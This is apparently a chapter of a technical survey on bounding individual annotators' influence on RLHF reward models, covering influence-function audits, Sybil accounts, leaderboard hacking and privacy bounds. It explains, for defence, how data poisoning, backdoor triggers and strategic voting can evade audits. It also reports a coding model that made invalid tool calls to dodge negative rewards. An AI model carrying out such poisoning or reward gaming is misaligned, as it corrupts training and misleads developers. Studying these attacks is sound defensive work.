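Developers can correct for unbalanced recruitment by giving each group a fixed share of total influence and dividing that share equally among its members. Coyne thinks this weighting may be appropriate when annotators provide evidence or have authority, but probably not when they extend the designers' judgement.

Suppose low-income students make up 40% of applicants but only 20% of the chatbot's users. Weighting them at 40% changes the gap from −1.39 to −0.41. The chatbot now reflects the applicants more accurately, but it still leaves out the grant. Each low-income student's influence also rises to 2%, compared with 0.75% for each other student, so one dishonest member of the smaller group can do more damage. Developers would also need to verify membership, because anyone could gain influence by claiming to belong.

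Wojtowicz and colleagues propose to limit harm directly by maximizing average welfare subject to a minimum for every person or group. They measure each person's welfare relative to a policy that chooses at random. The solution gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

In the running example, a minimum of zero would give the tenth annotator a veto. The policy would have to use each style half of the time, since anything else would make someone worse off than a random choice. If each person could instead lose up to half as much as they could gain, the policy could use style A 75% of the time. A minimum usually restricts the policy less when the policy makes many different choices, because it can make up for people's losses on one subject by giving them what they want on another.

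The researchers tested this on 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, describing responses by 15 features. Ordinary RLHF, the random lottery and a policy that maximized average welfare all left some people worse off than random choices would have. Minimums removed that harm but lowered average welfare. A few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of the drop, and leaving any one of them out would have made everybody else better off. The estimates for individuals are rough. Estimates of people's effects on one another from two random halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.39.

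Guaranteeing every person a minimum can give a few annotators much more influence than the rest, which is the opposite of what a cap does. It also gives people a reason to pretend that a policy would harm them. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a constraint closer to a cap, which limits how much accommodating one person may reduce everyone else's combined welfare. Developers could use both constraints, but the two may conflict. In the running example, guaranteeing the tenth annotator a minimum of zero would eliminate everything the other nine had gained over a random choice.

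Developers can also look for disagreement before deciding what to do about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. When they combined comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, the models detected the conflict without labels separating the two kinds. Judging responses by the bottom of the range reduced the share of adversarial prompts for which one model scored an unsafe answer higher from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy about helpfulness. This test involved two sets of instructions, but the same approach could flag responses that most annotators like and a minority strongly dislike.

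Some disagreements do not need a common answer. Gârbacea suggests letting each user's preferences shape their own responses, within safety limits that apply to everyone. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, both groups can have what they prefer. The college chatbot could tell low-income students about the grant without bothering anyone else. Users would also have little reason to exaggerate their preferences, because they would get the exaggerated responses themselves. But a user's preferences cannot settle whether a chatbot should help them make a poison, because that help could affect other people. Developers would still have to set those limits for everyone, and one annotator could still distort them.

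## Auditing annotators with influence functions

Developers can also train the reward model as usual, measure how much each annotator changed it, and investigate anyone whose effect looks too large or harmful. The direct way to measure an annotator's effect is to retrain the model without them. An influence function estimates the result of retraining without a second training run.

### Estimating one annotator's effect

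As in the force-over-curvature lemma, let h(θ) be the sum of one annotator's terms in the loss, and let F(θ) be the rest of the training objective, including any penalty. If the developers multiply the annotator's terms by a weight w, training minimizes

F(θ) + w · h(θ).

Ordinary training has w = 1, and w = 0 removes the annotator. At the optimum, ∇F(θ) + w ∇h(θ) = 0. When w changes, θ has to change too for this to remain true. Differentiating with respect to w gives the rate:

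(∇²F + w ∇²h) · dθ/dw + ∇h = 0.

Write H for the Hessian of the full objective, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature. At w = 1, dθ/dw = −H⁻¹∇h. Removing the annotator lowers w by 1, so if θ kept changing at the same rate all the way down, the weights would move by

H⁻¹ ∇h.

An annotator's estimated influence is the sum of the estimated influences of their comparisons, because ∇h is the sum of the gradients from those comparisons.

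The influence function, like the lemma's limit G/λ, divides a gradient by a curvature. The lemma uses the largest gradient the annotator could contribute and the smallest curvature the objective could have, while the influence function uses the actual values at the trained weights. Its estimate is usually much closer to the annotator's true influence, but it is not a guaranteed upper limit.

To find out whether an annotator's effect is harmful, developers need comparisons that they trust, known as a validation set. If L_val is the loss on those comparisons, giving the annotator more weight changes it at the rate

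−∇L_val · H⁻¹ ∇h.

A positive score means that the annotator's data make the model worse at predicting the trusted choices.

### Underestimating the most prolific annotators

In the running example, the model trained on all 360 comparisons gives A a probability of 0.35. Each of the tenth annotator's 180 choices of B contributes 0.35 to the gradient, for a total of 63. The curvature is 360 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 81.9. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the tenth annotator would raise the gap by 63/81.9 = 0.77, but the true change is 1.47.

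The estimate is too low because half of that curvature comes from the tenth annotator's own comparisons and would disappear if they were removed. A better estimate uses only the curvature of the remaining data, which is 40.95. This is one step of Newton's method from the trained weights towards the new optimum, and it gives 63/40.95 = 1.54.

| Comparisons from the tenth annotator, all for B | Influence function | One Newton step | True change in the gap |
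|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.27 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| 72 | +0.57 | +0.80 | +0.85 |
| 180 | +0.77 | +1.54 | +1.47 |
| 1,000 | +0.95 | +6.22 | +2.97 |

If the tenth annotator makes m comparisons, the influence function estimates the change as m/(54 + m), which is always less than 1. The true change is ln(1 + m/54), which has no upper limit, so the estimate is least accurate for the annotators with the most influence. The Newton step is better for moderate m but overshoots badly at m = 1,000, because the curvature at a gap of −2.12 is much lower than near the new optimum.

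The Newton step helps only if the developers apply it to all of the annotator's data at once. Removing a single comparison barely changes the curvature, so 180 separate Newton estimates still add up to only 0.77.

Even a poor estimate can rank annotators correctly. Each of the first nine has an estimated influence of −0.085, so the tenth, at +0.77, stands out. But if the tenth annotator splits the 180 comparisons across nine accounts, each account has an influence of +0.085, the same size as an honest annotator's. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem, known as masking, where data points that have a large effect together can each look unimportant alone.

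### Large reward models

The calculation is harder for a language model. Min and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains a much smaller set of added weights. That still left 42 million weights to train, and their Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

They therefore used an approximation called DataInf. It starts by replacing the Hessian with an average of simple matrices, one for each comparison, built from that comparison's gradient v. Inverting the average is still too expensive, so DataInf inverts each matrix separately and averages the results:

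H⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σ (1/λ) ( I − v vᵀ / (λ + v · v) ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, λ is a small positive constant, and H is the Hessian of the average loss. Computing an influence now takes only dot products between gradients.

DataInf averages inverses where the exact formula inverts an average, and the two generally give different results. In the running example, with λ close to zero, DataInf would overstate everyone's influence by 40% and put the tenth annotator's at 1.07. The ranking would stay the same because the example has only one weight, but with many weights the error could distort some annotators' influence more than others'. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case error grows with the size of each layer and that nobody can compute the exact answer for a model this large.

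Storage is the other obstacle, since each gradient takes up 160 megabytes. Min and colleagues shuffle the gradient's entries, multiply each by +1 or −1 at random, divide them into 65,536 equal groups and keep only the sum of each group. Applying the same shuffle and signs to every gradient approximately preserves their dot products. The gradients of 100,000 comparisons then take up 24 gigabytes instead of 15.6 terabytes. The whole calculation took about 11 hours, compared with 29 for DataInf alone, and detected biased labels about as well.

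This compression suits annotator audits because the compressed gradients can be added up. Developers could store one total for each of Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators in less than a gigabyte.

### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested their method by reversing some of the labels in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and then trying to find them. In one experiment, they marked the longer response as the winner throughout a fifth of the data, which reversed 6.56% of all the labels. In another, they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour more flattering responses, using flattery ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro.

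The validation set for the first experiment contained 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter response, and the set for the second contained 171 in which they had preferred the less flattering response. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reversed label scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Length | Flattery |
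|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy (uncertainty) of its prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the validation data | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the nearest validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro which response was better and flagged labels that disagreed with the models' answers. At the same rate of false alarms, the influence function caught more of the reversed labels, by 5 percentage points over GPT-4o for length and 15 for flattery.

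Most flags were still wrong, because reversed labels were rare. To catch 80% of the length-biased labels, the method also had to flag 34% of the unaltered ones. That makes about 790 correct flags and 4,700 false alarms, so about one flag in seven was right. For flattery, about one in sixteen was right.

Summing each annotator's scores should work better, because chance errors partly cancel across a person's comparisons while a consistent bias accumulates. Min and colleagues did not test this. Suppose an annotator always picks the longer response, which reverses about a third of their labels. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and their errors are independent, an AUC of 0.80 for single comparisons implies about 0.97 for an annotator with 50 comparisons.

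The method also found doubtful labels in Anthropic's original data. Four people, two of whom wrote the paper, judged the 100 comparisons that scored worst against the short-response validation set, without seeing the original labels. They disagreed with the label in 47 cases, agreed in 38 and called 15 a tie. In a random sample of 100, they disagreed in only 13. For flattery, they disagreed in 55 of the worst-scoring comparisons and 33 of the random ones. These labels are probably not all mistakes, since Anthropic's researchers also often disagreed with its workers.

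### Whoever chooses the validation set defines bias

When Min and colleagues looked for length bias using a validation set of longer preferred responses, the AUC fell to 0.202 because the method was flagging the unaltered labels. Fifty well-chosen comparisons were enough for good results, but 145 comparisons from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, gave an AUC of only 0.620.

In the running example, the choice of validation set can reverse which annotators look harmful. If A wins 70% of the validation comparisons, the tenth annotator gets a positive score and looks harmful. If the pharmacist from earlier chooses the validation set, and B wins every comparison, everyone's score stays the same size but changes sign, so the first nine annotators look harmful instead.

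Correcting labels therefore moves the reward model towards the validation set, whether or not the validation set is right. Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the worst length scores and retrained. When they reversed 9.84% of the data, accuracy on the short-response set rose from 50% to 64%, well above the 59% with the original labels, but accuracy on the long-response set fell from 45% to 38%. The corrections removed the artificial bias but also introduced a preference for short answers. The gain is also somewhat inflated, because they measured it on the same comparisons they had used to choose which labels to reverse.

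The newer *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) makes the same trade-off explicitly. It samples many slightly different versions of a trained reward model's weights and measures how each training comparison's loss varies with the loss on a benchmark. It then reweights the comparisons and retrains the model. The aim was to improve performance on questions where the correct answer is plainer than the wrong one, and to reduce it where the correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the first kind and fell by 14.0 on the second, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

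The new weights also unintentionally caused a sharp drop in accuracy on one category of safety questions. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training comparisons and confirmed the cause by experiment. A more detailed target improved overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the score on a second benchmark by 4.3 points. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions, so developers might be able to audit a dataset with a small model before training a large one.

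A validation set can also miss harm entirely. In a linear model with unrelated features, comparisons that contain a backdoor's trigger phrase have no effect on the loss for comparisons without it. An annotator who plants a backdoor would then get a score of zero on any validation set that lacks the trigger.

### Retraining without each annotator

Retraining avoids the errors of the influence function. For a linear reward model with a modest number of weights, it takes little compute, and it would give the correct figure of 1.47 for the tenth annotator. With a large language model, a full audit of Community Alignment would take 3,603 additional training runs.

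Many of those runs would also be hard to interpret, because neural network training is partly random. When Wang and colleagues trained their unmodified reward model five times on the same data with different random seeds, accuracy on the harder questions had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A typical Community Alignment annotator would normally have a much smaller effect than that. To detect it, developers would need several runs with and without each person, or to look at particular responses on which that person had unusual weight.

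A sensible compromise is to calculate every annotator's influence, using Newton steps for prolific annotators where possible, and to do leave-one-out retraining only for those who stand out. Developers could also leave out whole groups, as the InstructGPT paper did when it trained on labels from four fifths of its contractors. This takes few training runs and can reveal annotators who act together if they are in the same group. Leaving out one account at a time would not expose the nine accounts in the example.

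Retraining without an annotator's data also misses some of that annotator's effect. In projects like Anthropic's, early judgements helped determine which replies later annotators compared, and deleting an early annotator's data does not change those later comparisons.

### How few votes can change a ranking

On public leaderboards of AI models, much can depend on a few judgements. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, which gives each AI model a score, and ranks the AI models by score.

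Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the ranking. Their method calculates each vote's influence on the difference between two models' scores, removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and fits the scores again to check whether the ranking changes. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two changed which model came first. In both of those votes, a visitor had preferred a far weaker model to one of the two GPT-4 versions at the top.

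The top ranking is less fragile when the removed votes are chosen at random. Removing a random 1% of votes left the same model on top in 77 of 100 trials, and the leader never changed in eight other datasets. Confidence intervals describe random variation, so they are little help in detecting conclusions that depend on a few votes.

The top two models on Chatbot Arena had almost equal scores, which explains much of the result. When the researchers excluded the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. On MT-bench, which used mostly expert judges and carefully designed questions, it required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%).

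Near-ties matter in reward models too, because a policy can strongly favour a response that scores only slightly higher. A few comparisons that reverse a small difference can therefore change the policy considerably. Developers could adapt the method by adding up influences for each annotator and finding the fewest annotators whose removal would reverse a preference the developers care about. A reversal is real if refitting confirms it, but failing to find one proves little, because masking can hide the combination of annotators whose removal would cause it.

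Deliberately adding votes takes more effort. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated adding up to 10,000 votes to about 100,000 from LMArena, the same platform. Strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places, even though many of those votes were on pairs that did not include the model being promoted. Moving up two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. The number required grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size, which fits the earlier argument that an attacker's share of the data matters.

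One of their attacks would be hard to detect with any check on label quality. The manipulator votes honestly but asks questions only in a language that suits the favoured model. Asking questions in Hungarian, for example, moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Combining this attack with submitting extra copies of other models raised one model by 45 places. An annotator who writes their own prompts could influence a reward model in much the same way, and an expert reviewing their labels would find nothing wrong.

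Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose votes always help the same model, since ordinary votes should have mixed side effects. They also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. For reward models, the first suggestion means auditing each annotator's influence, with the usual problem that an honest person with consistent tastes looks the same as a manipulator.

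### Why an audit sets no limit in advance

An annotator's influence depends on the other annotators' choices. In the running example, the tenth annotator's first 20 choices of B move the gap by 0.32. If the other nine had always chosen A, the same 20 choices would have an infinite effect, as shown earlier, though the influence function would estimate it as exactly 1. A small measured influence in one dataset is therefore no evidence that the same behaviour would be harmless in another.

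An audit can only begin after the reward model is trained, whereas a cap or a regularized median applies before anyone knows what the annotators will do. If people are already using a policy trained with that reward model, finding the responsible annotator does not undo the effects.

Removing every annotator whose estimated influence exceeds a threshold and then retraining does not, in general, limit each annotator's influence to that threshold. The estimates can be too low, several accounts can each stay just below the threshold, and removing some annotators changes the influence of the rest. Adding one annotator could even push several others over the threshold, and removing those others might change the scores by far more than the threshold allows.

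### What to do with a flagged annotator

Removing flagged data has not yet produced clear gains in accuracy. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. They estimated influences with the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹∇L_val iteratively, without inverting the Hessian. Removing the worst 10% of comparisons and retraining improved accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Choosing which comparisons to remove by gradient similarity alone, ignoring curvature, did no better than removing them at random.

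Removing annotators can change the values a system learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 100 annotators who had rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators therefore made the group stricter, and it reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

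That does not show that the stricter verdicts were better. An annotator who rates every prompt about self-harm near 100 counts as consistent, while one who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones may not. The paper's simulations also drew only five annotators per prompt. Using only the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, but using only the inconsistent half also changed it for 11, so some reversals may reflect which annotators were sampled. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so developers cannot use those traits to screen for it when hiring.

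Asking people the same question twice tests consistency more directly and requires no validation set. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's questions. This can identify people who answer at random, but it would fail badly in the running example. The tenth annotator always chooses B, so they would pass every time. If the other nine choose A with 70% probability each time, they would contradict themselves on 42% of repeated questions, and a strict filter would remove them first.

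Developers could instead show flagged annotators where they differ from experts. Min and colleagues simulated this with an expert who labelled 432 comparisons and a less skilled annotator who labelled 8,218. Both judged responses on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted these qualities differently. The researchers used influence scores to identify which of the second annotator's labels conflicted with the expert's, then adjusted that annotator's weights to match. Agreement rose by 15.8 percentage points from about 73%. Real annotators would not adjust as precisely. In a project that asks for people's own opinions, coaching them to agree with an expert would also defeat the purpose.

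It is therefore better to read some of a flagged annotator's comparisons than to delete them all. If reading them doesn't show whether the tenth annotator is a vandal or a pharmacist, capping that person's comparisons at 20 is a reasonable fallback.

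## Where a bound on the reward model stops protecting

The limits described so far restrict an account's effect on the reward model, but developers want to limit a person's effect on the policy. One person may control many accounts, or many annotators may copy their answers from the same AI model. Later training can also turn a small change in the rewards into a large change in the policy's behaviour.

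### One source behind many accounts

Accounts on labelling platforms are for sale. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups that traded accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier pays more in Europe and the United States than in poorer countries, so workers elsewhere want accounts registered there. One trader claimed to set up ten accounts a day. A man who managed a team of workers in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These claims come from a market full of fraud, and the reporters paid $100 for an account they never received.

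Someone who controlled 40 accounts and made 67 comparisons with each, the median in Community Alignment, would supply 2,680 comparisons. That is more than the roughly 2,100 that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's policy, and a cap of 67 per account would not remove any of them. The limit on how far the 40 accounts together can move a score is 40 times the limit for one account, as it would be for 40 colluding annotators.

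Sometimes several people share one account. This does not weaken the guarantees, since a limit on the account also covers each person using it.

Annotators with separate accounts may also rely on the same AI assistant. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes WhatsApp groups where workers learn to have AI models do their tasks. Futurism reports that internal documents about a Scale AI project for Google include complaints that contractors submitted "GPT-generated thought processes."

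In the running example, suppose the first nine annotators let an assistant answer half of their comparisons, and it always picks B. A's share falls from 70% to 35% and the gap falls to −0.62, the same as when the tenth annotator submitted 180 comparisons, but now nobody has submitted more than 20. Removing any one of the nine leaves the gap at −0.62, so an audit that leaves out one account at a time would show no influence from any of them. A mistake in the written instructions could have the same effect.

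Some datasets have only one annotator, so removing that annotator would leave no ratings. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), for example, used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 supplied all the original ratings.

### Checking identities

The obvious defence against fake accounts is to check who is behind them, and robust aggregation is no substitute. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) simulated hospitals training a shared model while an attacker added fake participants. Three robust aggregation rules worked while the fakes were a minority, but all three failed once half of the participants were fake.

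Another defence gave less weight to participants whose updates resembled each other. It gave identical fakes no weight, even when they made up 60% of participants. But when each fake added random noise to its update, the fakes' updates resembled each other less than the honest hospitals' updates did, and the defence failed.

An identity check does not stop a real participant from submitting false data. It can also fail when real people rent out their identities. Outlier asks for identity documents, tax details and a phone number, so the traders recruit residents of richer countries to provide them. They then use residential proxies, which make a worker in Kenya appear to be at home in Spain. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it also monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts.

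Checks also add to the privacy risk of storing stable identifiers. Amin and colleagues note that developers might have to keep these identifiers for as long as they keep the raw data. People who worry most about privacy tend to change identifiers frequently, so a guarantee for each identifier protects them least. Developers can store a code instead of a name, but someone still has to make sure each person always gets the same code.

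### Passing trust between accounts

Tournesol, the video-rating website, avoids checking everyone by letting users vouch for each other. It fully trusts accounts with email addresses that are hard to obtain in bulk, such as those at who.int, and gives them a trust of 1. Everyone else starts at 0. If user u vouches for k people, each of them receives

0.8 × (trust of u) / (5 + k),

and nobody's total trust can exceed 1. The 5 in the formula means that vouching for a second or third person takes little away from the first.

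A fully trusted user who vouches for one account gives it a trust of 0.13. Vouching for ten gives them 0.53 in total, and no number of accounts can receive more than 0.8 together. Those accounts can vouch for others, but each step passes on less than 80% of the trust. The total trust that one user's vouches can create is therefore at most

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4

times that user's own trust. Hoang and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any network of vouches. If trust alone determined voting weight, a trusted user with an army of fake accounts could have at most five votes.

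Tournesol also gives some weight to users without trusted contacts. For each video, it limits these users' combined extra weight to two votes plus a tenth of the trusted users' total. This limit keeps fake accounts from taking over the score, but they can still take most of the weight that would otherwise go to genuine newcomers. If ten fully trusted users have judged a video, the untrusted users share three votes. Thirty genuine newcomers would get 0.1 votes each, but if someone added 300 fake accounts, each newcomer would get only 0.009.

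Tournesol halves the weight of private ratings because outsiders cannot check them for manipulation. Someone who fears retaliation from an employer or a government therefore has to choose between keeping their ratings private and having them count in full.

### Limits for groups and AI judges

Developers can also look for accounts that act together. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a system in which AI models answer questions and rank one another's answers. The system tracks how often each participant ranks another in the top half, which would happen about half the time by chance, and sharply reduces the weight of pairs that rank each other there much more often.

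Developers could measure how often two annotator accounts agree, which can weaken an attack even if it never catches anyone. In the running example, two of the first nine annotators would agree on 58% of comparisons if their choices were independent. If the tenth annotator used nine accounts, those accounts would always agree with each other. To match the honest annotators' rate, the tenth annotator would have to choose A 30% of the time, which would bring the gap to zero instead of −0.62.

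Honest annotators also agree with each other, especially on easy questions or when they share a background, so a discount for agreement could reduce the influence of a real minority. The discount also requires many pairs of accounts to judge the same responses, which is rare in preference datasets.

Developers can identify AI judges more easily if they run the judges themselves. They can then treat each model as one source, however many labels it supplies, but discarding labels to limit that source's share wastes a lot of data. Suppose 100 people make 20 comparisons each and an AI judge makes 18,000. To limit the judge to 10% of the data, the developers could use only 222 of its labels. They could instead keep all 18,000 and reduce their combined weight to that of 222 labels, which would preserve the variety of examples.

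Using several judges reduces dependence on each one. Sprejer and colleagues combined ten AI judges, each with its own criteria, to predict ratings by simulated people. The average of all ten explained 50% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 35% for the best single judge. A learned combination explained 58% and was less sensitive to biased judges than the average was. But the biases they tested only shifted or stretched a judge's scores without changing their order, so a judge that preferred the wrong responses would be a harder test. Ten prompts for the same model also share that model's blind spots, so counting them as one source is safer.

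### From rewards to behaviour

Even if developers know exactly who is behind every label, a limit on the reward model does not automatically limit the policy. Suppose that training perfectly maximizes the reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy π₀. The result is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The odds between two responses are then

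π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = ( π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x) ) · e^( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β ).

If an annotator can change each reward by at most L, they can change the difference between two rewards by at most 2L. The odds therefore change by at most a factor of

e^(2L/β).

With L = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the factor is e, or about 2.7.

The table shows an example with two responses that the reference policy gives equally often. Including the annotator changes the first response's reward from 0.05 above the second's to 0.05 below it.

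| β | Chance of the first response without the annotator | Chance with the annotator | Limit on the change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% | ×1.1 |
| 0.1 | 62% | 38% | ×2.7 |
| 0.02 | 92% | 8% | ×148 |
| Always pick the higher reward | 100% | 0% | none |

With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, L would have to be 0.01 to keep the factor at 2.7. Developers can therefore tell little from a value of L until they have also chosen β.

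The same formula provides some privacy without added noise, because the policy picks its responses at random. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, prove that one sampled response is differentially private with ε = 2L/β, which is 1 in the main example. But the guarantee weakens with each response someone sees, and after ten the total ε could be 10.

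The limit on steering applies to each response separately, however many the policy gives, so the effect can compound over a conversation. A particular sequence of ten replies could become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely.

Real training only approximates the ideal policy. Zhang and colleagues show that the privacy guarantee weakens by 2a if every response's probability stays within a factor of e^a of its ideal value. Developers cannot check this condition for every response a language model might give.

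### Always choosing the best response

Bounding changes to the reward model does not bound changes to a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when two responses tie for the highest reward, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the policy from one to the other. Choosing at random among tied responses does not prevent such jumps. If ten responses tie, a tiny increase in one response's reward raises its probability from 10% to 100%.

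If each reward changes by at most L, the new choice originally scored at most 2L below the old one. This bound offers little protection if the reward model's scores don't reflect an important difference, such as a security flaw in one of two similar programs.

Xu also proves that rewarding the policy for randomness restores a limit. The penalty in RLHF has a similar effect, but developers lose that protection if, after training, they always use the policy's most probable response.

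Picking the best of several samples, as Cho and Sun's system does, falls in between. Suppose the original model uses styles A and B equally often and the system picks the best of four responses. If A scores slightly higher than B, the system uses A 94% of the time. If an annotator reverses the order of the scores, it uses A 6% of the time. But best-of-four selection can make a response at most four times as likely as under the original model, so an annotator cannot use it to make very rare responses common.

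### Why differential privacy carries over

Differential privacy survives even when the policy always picks the highest reward. Let M(D) be the private reward model and T the procedure that turns it into a policy. For any set O of policies, let R be the set of reward models that T turns into a policy in O. Then

Pr[ T(M(D)) ∈ O ] = Pr[ M(D) ∈ R ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ R ] + δ.

The last probability is the chance of getting a policy in O from D′, so the policy has the same guarantee as the reward model. If T is random, the argument applies to each possible set of its random choices.

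In the earlier case, an annotator switches such a policy completely by moving a reward gap from +0.01 to −0.01. If the developers first add Laplace noise of scale 0.1 to the gap, the same change lowers the chance that A wins only from 55% to 45%. The policy can still switch, but the annotator has little control over whether it does.

The proof fails if T uses the annotators' data again, whether by reusing their prompts or by using their comparisons to choose between versions of the policy. If each use is private, the ε's add up. One way to avoid this is to use different people for each stage. Cho and Sun note that when separate private procedures use separate parts of a dataset, the total ε is the largest of the individual values, not their sum. For annotator-level privacy, all of a person's data has to be in the same part. Splitting the data this way leaves less for each stage.

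### Repeated rounds of feedback

Many developers collect new feedback on each new policy. Wu and colleagues describe a version in which two policies each write a response and a person chooses between them. The developers then refit the rewards to all the feedback so far and build the next policy from the original reference policy.

If each round instead started from the previous policy, the effects of successive reward models would multiply. After T rounds, the limit on the change in odds would be e^(2LT/β), which is 148 after five rounds with L = 0.05 and β = 0.1. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also found that restarting from the original policy was the most robust option, although it left less room for improvement. The study examined policies exploiting errors in reward models, not the influence of annotators. Its gains levelled off after three rounds, so further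 rounds may increase an annotator's influence without much benefit.

Even with restarting, early annotators affect what later ones see. In the running example, if the first round produces a gap of −0.62 and β is 0.1, the policy uses style A only about once in 500 responses. If both responses in each later comparison come from this policy, only about 0.4% of pairs will contain both styles, so the nine annotators who prefer A will rarely get a chance to correct the mistake. A bound on the reward model does not cover this effect because it is derived with everyone else's comparisons held fixed. Wu and colleagues use their second policy to explore responses whose rewards are uncertain, which could bring style A back.

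Differential privacy covers this indirect effect as long as later annotators see only responses from private models. But each time the developers retrain on someone's data, that person's ε grows. Randomized response is an exception because developers who store only the randomized answers can reuse them in every round without increasing ε, although any new answers still increase it.

Frequent updates use up a privacy budget quickly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, there would be 144 updates in 30 days. If each one used a person's data with ε = 0.1, the total ε would be 14.4, which offers almost no protection. A company could promise a daily limit instead, but Amin and colleagues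 point out that this only changes the definition without reducing the person's overall exposure.

The policy can also affect which feedback counts. Cursor's team discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. The model learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Rules that discard suspicious feedback could create similar loopholes.

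### Training without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model whose scores developers could limit before training the policy. Suppose only one annotator ever compares a particular pair of responses, and the policy can change the odds between them without affecting anything else. The DPO loss for that comparison keeps falling as the odds of the chosen response rise, so no finite odds minimize it, even though the loss includes the reference policy. In practice, the result depends on when training stops. With a reward model that limits each annotator's effect on any score to L = 0.05, and a β of 0.1, the same person could change the odds by a factor of at most 2.7.

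DPO is equivalent to fitting a linear reward model if the policy's log-odds are linear in fixed features. In that case, a penalty on large weights limits each annotator's effect, by the force-over-curvature lemma. The linearity condition does not hold when a whole language model is trained.

Developers can also add noise during DPO training, so the privacy guarantee covers the policy directly. But the noise then changes the model that writes the responses, and Cho and Sun warn that this can make the policy worse than the original model. In their system, noise in the reward model can only lead to a poor choice among responses that the original model wrote.
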